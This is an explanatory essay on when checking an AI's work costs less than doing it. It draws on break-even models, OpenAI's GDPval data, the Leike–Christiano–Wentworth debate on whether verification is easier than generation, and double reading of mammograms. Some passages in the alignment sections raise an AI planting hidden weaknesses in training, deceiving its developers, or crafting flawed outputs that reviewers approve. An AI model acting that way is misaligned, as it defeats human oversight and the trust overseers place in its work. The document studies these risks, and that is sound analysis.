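# When is checking an AI's work cheaper than doing it? Evidence from radiology and pathology

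## What checking costs and when it pays

People who use AI systems at work can often either do a task themselves or have the AI do it and check the result. Checking saves effort only if it takes much less effort than doing the work, and it is safe only if the checker catches enough of the bad outputs. Many plans in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, depend on the claim that checking is easier than doing. Radiology and pathology are good places to test that claim. Specialists in both fields have re-read each other's work for decades and now also read alongside AI, and researchers have recorded how much effort the second look takes and what it catches.

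### Reading images and slides

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images, such as CT scans and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and writes a report for the doctor who ordered them. A pathologist examines tissue and cells, usually under a microscope, and reports on what they show. When a surgeon removes a lump, a pathologist decides whether it is cancer. Both jobs consist largely of looking at something and making a judgement about it, which specialists call "reading" a case.

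Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 10 of them have cancer. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% finds 8 of the cancers, misses 2, and flags about 50 of the 990 healthy people. The clinic then recalls everyone the reader flagged, which means calling them back for further tests, and most of them turn out to be healthy. A reader who flags more readily will miss fewer cancers but cause more healthy people to be recalled.

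In double reading, two specialists interpret the same image or slide. This resembles checking, but it doesn't necessarily save work, because a second reader who starts from the bare image does the whole task again. The second reading takes less effort only when the second reader can rely on the first reader's work, and a reader who relies on it too heavily will catch very few errors.

### The break-even rule

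Let C be what it costs a person to do the task from scratch and V what it costs to decide whether a finished output is acceptable, both in minutes. Ignore the cost of running the AI, which is usually small next to an expert's time. The person checks every output, accepts the ones that look right and redoes the others from scratch. If r is the share of outputs that the person redoes, the average task takes

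V + rC

minutes. Doing everything by hand takes C minutes. Checking is therefore cheaper when V + rC is less than C, which is the same as

V/C < 1 − r.

A checker who redoes one output in five saves time as long as each check takes less than 80% of the time needed to do the task. If half the outputs need redoing, the limit falls to 50%. Checking can therefore be fairly slow and still save time, provided that the AI's work rarely needs redoing. But V limits the speedup however good the AI becomes. Even with a perfect AI, when r is zero, each task still takes V minutes, so the work can never go faster than C/V times its old speed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, compares this limit to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole.

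The rule compares V with the effort a person would need to do the task, not the effort the AI needed. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI-assisted solution to a nearly 15-year-old open problem about a machine-learning method. Reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the AI models, but checking was still worthwhile because it took far less work than finding a proof unaided would have.

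Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that V grows in proportion to the size of the output, because any meaningful check has to inspect at least some fixed fraction of it. The exception is work that a machine can check, such as code with tests or a formal proof. For scientific papers, Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, says that a checker has to find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions that the author left unstated, and see whether the evidence supports the claims. The author arranges the argument once, but every reader has to reconstruct it. In Ma's view, AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing a plausible paper without comparably reducing the effort of checking it.

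If an AI marks a spot on a chest X-ray, a radiologist can quickly check whether it is right. But if the AI reports that the X-ray is clear, the radiologist can confirm this only by searching the whole image, which is most of the work of reading it without the AI. V is therefore low for findings that the AI reports and may come close to C for those it misses.

### Errors that get through

The break-even rule counts only time, so it favors a checker who approves everything at a glance. For that checker, V and r are both close to zero. The rule should also count errors.

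Suppose a task takes 10 minutes to do and 4 minutes to check, and the AI is right 90% of the time while a person working alone is right 95% of the time. Out of 100 AI outputs, 10 are wrong. A checker who catches 60% of errors redoes 6 of these and misses 4, so the average task takes 4 + 0.06 × 10 = 4.6 minutes. The checker also gets 5% of the redone cases wrong, which adds 0.3 errors per 100 tasks and brings the total to 4.3. In this example, checking takes less time than doing the task (4.6 minutes instead of 10) and leaves fewer errors (4.3 per 100 instead of 5), even though the AI makes twice as many mistakes as the person.

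Now lower the catch rate to 30% and change nothing else.

| Way of working | Minutes per task | Errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 10 | 5 |
| Check, catch rate 60% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Check, catch rate 30% | 4.3 | about 7.2 |

The worse checker is faster, because someone who notices fewer errors has fewer to redo. Anyone who measured only the time would prefer this checker. With these numbers the catch rate has to reach about 53% before checking leaves no more errors than doing. (If the AI were at least as accurate as the person, any catch rate would do.)

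Whether the 30% checker is still worth using depends on how long an escaped error takes to fix. Compared with doing the task, checking saves 5.7 minutes per task but lets through 2.15 more errors per 100 tasks. Dividing 5.7 by 0.0215 gives about 265 minutes saved per additional error, so checking saves time overall only if fixing an escaped error takes less than that. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and takes the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it provides.

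Lijo applies the same calculation to real data from an experiment in which business consultants tackled a problem that the researchers had picked because the AI model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the AI saved time overall only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Few business decisions can be reversed that quickly. The harm of a missed cancer is awkward to measure in minutes, but it is hard to imagine a conversion that would put it below 265.

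The worked example assumes that the checker never rejects correct work, but real checkers do. Suppose the checker that catches 60% of errors (its sensitivity) also rejects one in ten correct outputs (a specificity of 90%). For every 100 tasks, people would then redo 9 correct outputs as well as the 6 wrong ones. The average time would rise from 4.6 to 5.5 minutes per task, with about 4.8 errors per 100 tasks. Checking would still be better than doing the work from scratch, though 9 of the 15 rejections would be mistakes. The example also assumes that people redo rejected cases as accurately as any others. That is probably optimistic, since the cases an AI gets wrong may well be hard for people too.

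### How hard the checker looks

In practice, a checker who spends longer catches more, so V and the catch rate, which we have treated separately so far, are linked. The checker also decides how long to spend, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that decision mathematically.

In their model, a worker chooses how much of the work to hand to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the output. With no effort, the worker catches no errors. The catch rate rises with effort along a concave curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, because a quick look finds the glaring errors and the subtle ones take much longer. The cost of checking follows a convex curve, rising faster as the worker moves from scanning the output to recomputing results and consulting colleagues. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task. The average cost of a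 delegated task is still V + rC, but V and r now both depend on effort. The worker weighs this cost against a personal benefit from success and a personal loss from failure.

Huang and colleagues derive sudden jumps in behaviour from these smooth curves. For any given level of checking effort, the worker should delegate every task if delegating one leaves them better off than doing it by hand, and none if it leaves them worse off. The worker therefore does the tasks by hand, delegates them and checks, or delegates them without checking, and a tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can switch them from one to another. The jumps depend on this all-or-nothing choice. When the researchers add a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes gradual.

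The worker's best choice can be bad for the employer, who has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. Suppose the worker is poor at spotting errors and the task takes 1 unit of effort. Handing the task to the AI unchecked would save the worker that unit but lower the success rate by 10 percentage points, an average loss of 1.4 units to the worker, so the worker does the task.

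Then the AI improves to 70%. By handing the task over, the worker now loses only 0.7 units from extra failures and still saves 1, so the worker delegates and does not check. The employer loses 1.3 units from extra failures and saves 0.3 in effort. The better AI has left the employer 1 unit worse off, even though nobody was careless or misinformed. Huang and colleagues find that more workers check when an employer can observe the checking and pays them for it directly.

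Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while verifying the result stays expensive because it takes human time. A growing body of work is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms that deploy AI there without checking keep the gains while others share the risk. Both papers are theoretical and show that sensible people could check too little, but they don't establish how often this happens.

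Huang and colleagues show how their model could use real data, taking as an example one clinician from a public collection of chest X-ray readings. The clinician read 38 cases, and a reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone was right 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output 39.5%. Working backwards through their formulas, they infer that checking took about 62% as much time as doing the reading and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician easily passed the break-even test on time alone, but gave fewer right answers with the AI than without it.

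That 9% catch rate is weak evidence because it depends on a single X-ray. The AI alone got 14 cases right, and the clinician with the AI got 15. The calculation also assumes that the clinician let the AI do the reading and then checked it, but a doctor with both the image and the AI's output on screen may simply have read the image. The authors offer the calculation as an illustration. Studies that time radiologists as they edit AI-drafted reports are a more reliable source for V.

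Lijo calculates how long a person should check, assuming that at every moment the checker is equally likely to find an error that is still there. If finding an error takes k minutes on average, the catch rate after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k). The checker wants to minimize total time, including the time lost later to missed errors. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error loses 600 minutes later, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time (5 / (600 − 10)). If the AI's error rate is higher than that and the checker knows it, the checker should check just long enough to bring escaped errors down to 0.85%.

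As a result, 0.85% of outputs go out with errors whether the AI is wrong 2% or 20% of the time. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and nobody should check it. Showing that an AI has reached that point also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident, someone has to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

Misplaced trust also wastes time in the same model. A checker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of clock time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted, as long as the AI's true error rate is above roughly 8.5%. Lijo tested the prediction by having an AI model check short financial briefs with nine figures each, 30% of which contained planted errors. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave the rate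 as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. Lijo cautions that this is not direct evidence about people. The exact numbers depend on the search assumption, but too much trust makes checking faster and worse regardless of that assumption.

### Review and redo in office work

OpenAI has published estimates of both V and C for office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans from 44 occupations, and had experts compare AI versions with human ones. On the 220 publicly released tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. The times for doing the tasks are the experts' own estimates, validated by other experts, and the review times come from software logs.

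V/C is therefore 0.27, and by the break-even rule review saves time if the expert accepts more than about 27% of the outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues use the same rule but add the model's running time. In their calculation, the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. They count an output as passing if expert graders preferred it to the human version. GPT-4o, an older model, passed 12.5% of the time and slowed the work to 0.87 times the unaided speed. o4-mini passed 29.1% of the time and just about broke even, at 1.02 times. GPT-5 passed 39% of the time and reached 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the expert kept asking for new attempts until one passed. Its savings in money were slightly larger, at 1.18 and 1.63 times.

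These gains are modest compared with the headline figure in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which reported that the models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. The announcement notes that this figure covers only the models' running time and fees and leaves out human oversight.

The 1.12 figure may be too low, because an output that loses to an expert's version may still be usable. When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the bottom of a range. The top is 3.56, the speedup if the expert reviewed every output and never had to redo one.

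The estimate is weaker on errors. The formula has no catch rate, so it assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad output. Yet the expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time about which version was better, even though they had several versions to compare, including one by a human expert. An ordinary checker lacks that help but presumably spends less time reading, so the 109 minutes could be too high or too low. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If a 3% share of failures includes a few ruinous ones, that omission could matter more than everything in the formula.

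AI models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human version on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. With that pass rate and the old review and doing times, the average task would take 109 + 0.151 × 404, or about 170 minutes, making the work 2.4 times as fast as it is for an unaided expert. The comparison with GPT-5's 39% overstates the improvement somewhat, because the 84.9% includes ties. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees, so at Epoch, at least, someone still has to check what the models produce.

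At GPT-5.5's pass rate, review takes up nearly two thirds of the remaining time. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every output, even a flawless model could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast as doing it unaided. Most of the time that can still be saved is now review time (V). An expert can reduce V by finding a better way to check or by checking less, and timing the review doesn't show which of these happened.

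## The argument that checking is easier than doing

An expert who reviews an AI's legal brief could have written the brief instead. Alignment researchers are mostly concerned with a later stage, when AI does work that no person could have done. If people can still judge such work, they can train and supervise an AI more able than they are; otherwise they have to take its work on trust.

Developers commonly train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. The method depends on people recognising good work. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, says that AI keeps taking on harder tasks but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably judge does not rise with it, so at some point RLHF should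 start to fail. If people can judge harder work than they can produce, that point comes only after AI has overtaken them at doing the work.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, usually by having AI assist them. In Leike's example, an AI writes a program too large for a person to check. A second AI points to a line and identifies an input that makes it fail, so the person only has to confirm the bug. Researchers could train this assistant on tasks that people can judge alone, use it to help people judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. At each step, judging has to be easier than doing. People also have to know when to trust the assistant, which Leike calls an open problem.

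### Leike's and Christiano's versions

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposes that AI should do most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies put far less effort into assessing employees than the employees put into their jobs. Leike also notes that checking is hard in the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what a product contains, and many products are of poor quality.

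His most detailed example is academic peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. That makes V/C about 0.012, far below the 0.27 OpenAI measured for office work. Yet in an experiment, separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

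The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw. The experiment therefore shows that a check that takes very little effort picks up something about a paper, but it doesn't measure what share of flaws reviewers catch. Leike says only that checking seems to be easier than doing when the task is writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

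He doesn't think the principle always holds. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also says his examples don't prove the principle for alignment research, though he thinks they are strong evidence for it. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, he argues, a person who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. That is a fair point about human research, where reviewers rely on researchers usually trying to be right, but an AI might be trying to get flawed work approved.

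Leike discusses that possibility too. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss the weakness. Reviewers also can't safely test a program by running it if they suspect that it will attack the computer. In that case, he says, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw, so V would be greater than C.

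Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes a stronger claim with less argument. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, who had argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In practical research and development, he wrote, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expects AI systems to help by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes well before they can double the pace of AI research.

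Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

### The analogy with NP

Leike and others also appeal to computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can quickly solve, and NP is, roughly, the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems that are not in P, so that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

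Suppose someone wants to know whether any of the numbers 13, 18, 26, 35, 41 and 57 add up to 102. There are 63 possible selections, and finding the right one takes trial and error. But if someone suggests 26, 35 and 41, two additions are enough to confirm it. With 60 numbers, there would be more than a billion billion selections, but checking one would take at most 59 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but no known method stays fast on all such puzzles as they grow.

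Not every task is easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking much easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests can save someone from reading slowly through a program. Somebody has to produce the key or the tests, so preparation helps most when the same key or tests can check many outputs.

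### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks the NP analogy is close to circular. A problem belongs to NP because its solutions are easy to check, so he says the analogy shows only that checking is easier than doing among problems where checking is easy. This is a little harsh, because every problem with easily checked solutions could also be easy to solve, and it would be a real discovery that some are not. But Wentworth is right that the analogy can't tell us whether solutions are easy to check in alignment research, or in anything else people hand to an AI.

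He offers a counterexample in which the work is easy to do but, in general, impossible to check. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, since the program can just print one word and stop. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains.

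Wentworth gives more everyday examples in the comments on a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). In one, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch, and the launch fails. Each worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was to blame. In the other, a shopper wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values, which they couldn't write down. Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a hard problem in the computer science sense, because nobody has defined what a right answer would be. That seems correct, and it further weakens the NP analogy. Checking the sum to 102 is easy partly because everyone agrees on what counts as success.

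### Rejecting what you can't verify

Several commenters on Wentworth's first post replied to the halting example. One said that a checker doesn't have to rule on every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one too tangled to understand can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Another pointed out that checking, in the definition of NP, means checking a solution together with evidence for it. In the halting example, the programmer supplied no evidence.

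A claim can be much easier to check when it comes with evidence. The newsletter Computer Things notes that a programmer can support the claim that a program halts by saying how many steps it takes. The checker then runs it for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped, though the number could be absurdly large. Similarly, if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and hands over only the product, confirming that it is the product of two primes would be practically impossible, because the checker would have to recover the primes. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that internet security depends on nobody being able to do that. If the person hands over the two primes as well, the check is quick. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, study the same contrast formally by comparing how hard it is to discover true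 statements about a program with how hard it is to check statements that someone supplies.

So a checker can demand work that comes with its own evidence and reject the rest. But a checker who rejects everything unclear will reject some good work, which raises r and makes it harder to break even. If no person can do the task, the AI has to redo any rejected work itself, and it may never produce a version that people can follow.

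The policy also protects checkers only from problems they notice. A commenter on Wentworth's later post divides hard-to-check outputs into those that leave the reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can reject, and those that the reviewer confidently approves after missing a problem. The commenter thinks good reviewers rarely make the second mistake, but admits that bugs still get through. Wentworth worries that an AI working against the checker would search for outputs of the second kind. The option of asking the AI to try again wouldn't help, because the checker would see no reason to use it.

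The two sides also disagree about how much a checker needs to catch. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to find every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. His opponent, a commenter, replied that if including an error carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He also said that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That may be enough when a supervisor sees many outputs and can withdraw an AI after the first proven fraud, but not when one missed error could be catastrophic.

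### "Easier" and "easy"

Another reply is that Wentworth attacks the wrong claim. In his 2024 post, he says that close study would reveal flaws in most of his household items, such as his keyboard, desk, chair and fridge, that he hadn't noticed when he bought them. A badly placed screen, for example, can give someone a sore neck for a long time before they work out why. He concludes that checking is hard in general and that AI-written alignment research will be bad in similarly unnoticed ways.

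Commenters answered that this shows only that checking isn't easy, while the claim was that checking is *easier* than doing. People can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one. To refute that claim, Wentworth would have to show that building a better fridge from scratch is easier than noticing what is wrong with the one in the shop. Some commenters also disputed the post's suggestion that Christiano thinks checking is easy in general.

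This reply is right about effort, but it doesn't show that checking is safe. Wentworth answers that a single property that is hard to verify can block the whole plan if people's survival depends on it. His main example is whether an AI is strategically deceiving its developers. A checker who can verify every other property with less effort than building the system would still be in danger.

### Cost, reliability and better AI

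People who say that checking is easier than doing may mean that checking costs less, that it is reliable, or that both will remain true as AI improves. Each claim needs separate evidence.

The strongest evidence that checking is easier than doing concerns the effort involved. In peer review, hiring and shopping, people judge things with a small fraction of the effort it took to make them. But knowing that a check takes little effort doesn't tell us much about what share of errors it catches. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of quickly checking a proposed answer to 4 × 28 + 15 by working out only the last digit. The correct answer is 127, so this check catches the wrong answer 138 but passes 137, which is also wrong.

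A checker also has to act on what the check shows. Kawada and Kellis measured separately whether language models could judge a proposed answer and whether they would then use it. On one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer later adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they received it as outside evidence. The study tested AI models, not people, but a human checker could also sign off on work after recognizing that it was wrong.

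Leike's own experiments at OpenAI show why reliability needs a separate test. In his 2022 essay, he reports that people found 50% more flaws in written summaries when an AI suggested criticisms. But finding more flaws isn't the same as correctly deciding which outputs to accept. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a test of that decision. People judged whether AI-written code was correct without running it, and some had help from an AI trained to point out bugs. Those with help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

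Evidence that checking works today may also not apply to more capable AI. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that people can still read and understand what AI models produce, and that many current methods depend on this. Once people no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks, those methods won't work in the same way. He reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though his team spent much of 2025 on them. He is still optimistic because he thinks people only need to check an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, their own field. That AI could then work out how to align more capable systems.

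The break-even rule doesn't help with an AI that can do tasks no person can. For those tasks C is in effect infinite, so any check that a person can finish is cheaper than doing the work. Whether to use the AI then depends on the catch rate. Better AI could raise the catch rate by giving checkers better assistants, or lower it by making errors harder to see. Training could also lower it, because an AI that learns from people's approval is rewarded for errors they fail to notice.

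### Checking a finding and checking an absence

If the target for the six numbers is changed from 102 to 100, no selection adds up to it, but it is hard to see what someone who knew this could show a checker. They could list all 63 selections with their totals, but the checker would have to redo every addition to confirm the list. NP requires a quick check only when the answer is yes, as Computer Things points out. Most computer scientists believe that no quick check works for every "no" answer to puzzles like this one, though this too is unproved.

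Some absences are easy to confirm. If all six numbers were even and the target were odd, anyone could see at once that no selection would work. A checker needs a shortcut like this to confirm an absence easily, and often none exists.

Programmers face the same problem in testing. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. In Leike's first talk, the person can confirm each bug that the assistant reports, but the assistant may not report them all. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post asked how this could ever be enough. An AI can report a problem, people can fix it, and the AI can look for another, but at some point it will say that the program is fine. People most need to check that statement, and doing so means searching everywhere someone could have hidden a flaw.

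Medical images may work the same way: a radiologist has to search a chest X-ray again to confirm that it is clear, for example. If so, checking a reported finding should be quicker than checking a clear report, and checkers should catch a larger share of the AI's false alarms than of its misses. Both predictions are inferences from the NP analogy and have not been established for doctors, but they can be tested against the medical cases.

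The analogy may not fit medicine well. A radiologist can search a whole X-ray in minutes, whereas the search through 60 numbers is extremely long, so the analogy doesn't predict how much faster checking will be than doing. Medical findings are also less clear-cut than sums. Two pathologists can look at the same cells and disagree about whether they are cancerous, so a finding may be quick to locate but still hard to judge.

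Wentworth's halting example, however, is a weaker objection here. Reading a scan means answering a question about it, so a checker can always answer the same question independently and compare the results. V should therefore seldom be much greater than C. But a checker who does this for every clear scan saves no time, and will probably miss some of the same cancers a doctor working alone would miss.

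Most reports also make both kinds of claim. An AI that reports one lump in a breast implies there are no others, so a radiologist who confirms that lump and stops looking has checked only part of the report.

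## Two people read every mammogram

One way to avoid checking only part of a report is to have a second person read the whole image. England's breast screening programme does this for every woman it screens. It records each reader's decision, and cancer registries later report many of the cancers both readers missed, so researchers can measure what the second reading adds.

Much of the evidence comes from CO-OPS, a trial that Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick and colleagues ran at 46 English screening centres from late 2012. They designed it to test whether readers miss cancers as they tire, and researchers later used the trial's records to study double reading more generally.

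### From mammogram to recall

The programme invites women for a mammogram every three years, from age 50 until their 71st birthday. In 2023–24 it invited 2.5 million women and performed 1.95 million mammograms (Hill and Roadevin, 2026, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*). Each examination produces four images, two of each breast.

*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the routine. A centre groups the examinations into batches of 30 to 50 women. One reader goes through a batch and decides whether to recall each woman, and then a second reader does the same. If both readers clear a woman, she gets her next invitation in three years. If both want to recall her, she usually comes back for a physical examination, more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. If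 they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to limit the number of recalls.

The readers are radiologists, other breast doctors and specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues. The mean was 69 seconds because some cases take much longer. The programme detects cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women.

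Economists who model the programme assign the second reading the same cost as the first. In *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*, Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023) put each reading at £5.90, while Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost at £25.11. In both estimates V equals C, so the National Health Service (NHS) pays for the work twice to get a better result. Because radiologists are scarce, researchers are testing AI as one of the two readers.

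### What the second reading adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used CO-OPS records of 805,206 women at 33 centres. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. The programme detected 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. Double reading also recalled 5,432 fewer women than the first readers alone would have.

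That works out at one extra cancer detected for every 1,284 second readings. At 69 seconds each, those readings take about 25 hours. They cost roughly £7,600 at the lower price per reading and £32,000 at the higher one. These figures exclude the cost of arbitration and the savings from the eight or nine recalls avoided for each extra cancer detected.

A Spanish study reached a figure between the two. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) used records of 28,636 examinations in Barcelona. Double reading found 148 cancers, and the first readers alone would have found 137. Finding the 11 extra cancers cost €183,523 in staff time and tests, or €16,684 each, about twice the average cost of finding a cancer by single reading. With so few extra cancers, that figure is very uncertain, and the difference in detection rates could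 easily have been due to chance.

Both studies assume that first readers would make the same decisions if nobody read after them. A reader who knows a colleague will look at the same images might take less care, or flag more doubtful cases because arbitration can dismiss them. Either would make the second reading look more useful than it is.

The extra cancers in England were also less advanced. Of those that only the second reader found, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive cancers among them averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the rest, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed her, and treating those harms her without any benefit. The 8.9% therefore probably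 overstates how much the second reading improves women's health, though the study can't show by how much.

Arbitration accounts for the fall in recalls, because without it a second reader can only add to them. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first readers' recalls led to 616 detected cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, and the recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. A systematic review reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms* pooled studies of both methods and found that double reading had a sensitivity of 85.7%, compared with 80.4% for single reading, but produced 47 false alarms per 1,000 screens instead of 41.

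Arbitration takes little work because readers disagree about only 3% to 4% of women. It also covers less than a full reading, since arbitrators can remove a false alarm but never see a cancer that both readers missed. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* describes the same trade-off for centres that can't read every mammogram twice. Rereading only the normal screens increases recalls, while rereading only the abnormal ones reduces them. The Partnership considers the second option more realistic for Canada. A centre that chose it would check the first reader's findings but not the much larger number of all-clears.

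Arbitrators make mistakes too. In Norway, where a group discusses every case that either reader finds suspicious, *Screening-detected breast cancers* reports that 23.6% of the cancers found by screening came from cases the readers had disagreed on. The groups dismissed 40,312 examinations, and 117 of the women were later diagnosed with interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Some of these may have been new cancers that nobody could have seen at the time.

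A second look can also be much quicker. Diagnostic Imaging's *Even experts benefit from double reading* (2004) reports that at Massachusetts General Hospital, a first reader took about 90 minutes to read 60 or so cases, and a second reader took about five minutes to check them for anything missed. That makes V/C about 0.06. Across 183,585 mammograms, the second readers found 18 more cancers, an increase of 2.5%. Each extra cancer took about 14 hours of second reading, compared with 25 in England, but the quick look added a much smaller share of cancers. The comparison is rough because the two programmes differed in many other ways.

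### When the second reader can see the first decision

English centres differ in whether they show the second reader the first reader's opinion. The software can hide the opinion behind the word "Entered", which blinds the second reader, but many centres leave it visible. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using CO-OPS records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women.

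Seeing the first reader's decision apparently made second readers more likely to recall women whom the first reader had recalled, but no more likely to clear women whom the first reader had cleared. Some radiologists call this kind of copying alliterative error. Among women at their first screen whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled 74.7% when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age and for differences between readers and centres. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader recalled about 2.3% in both arrangements.

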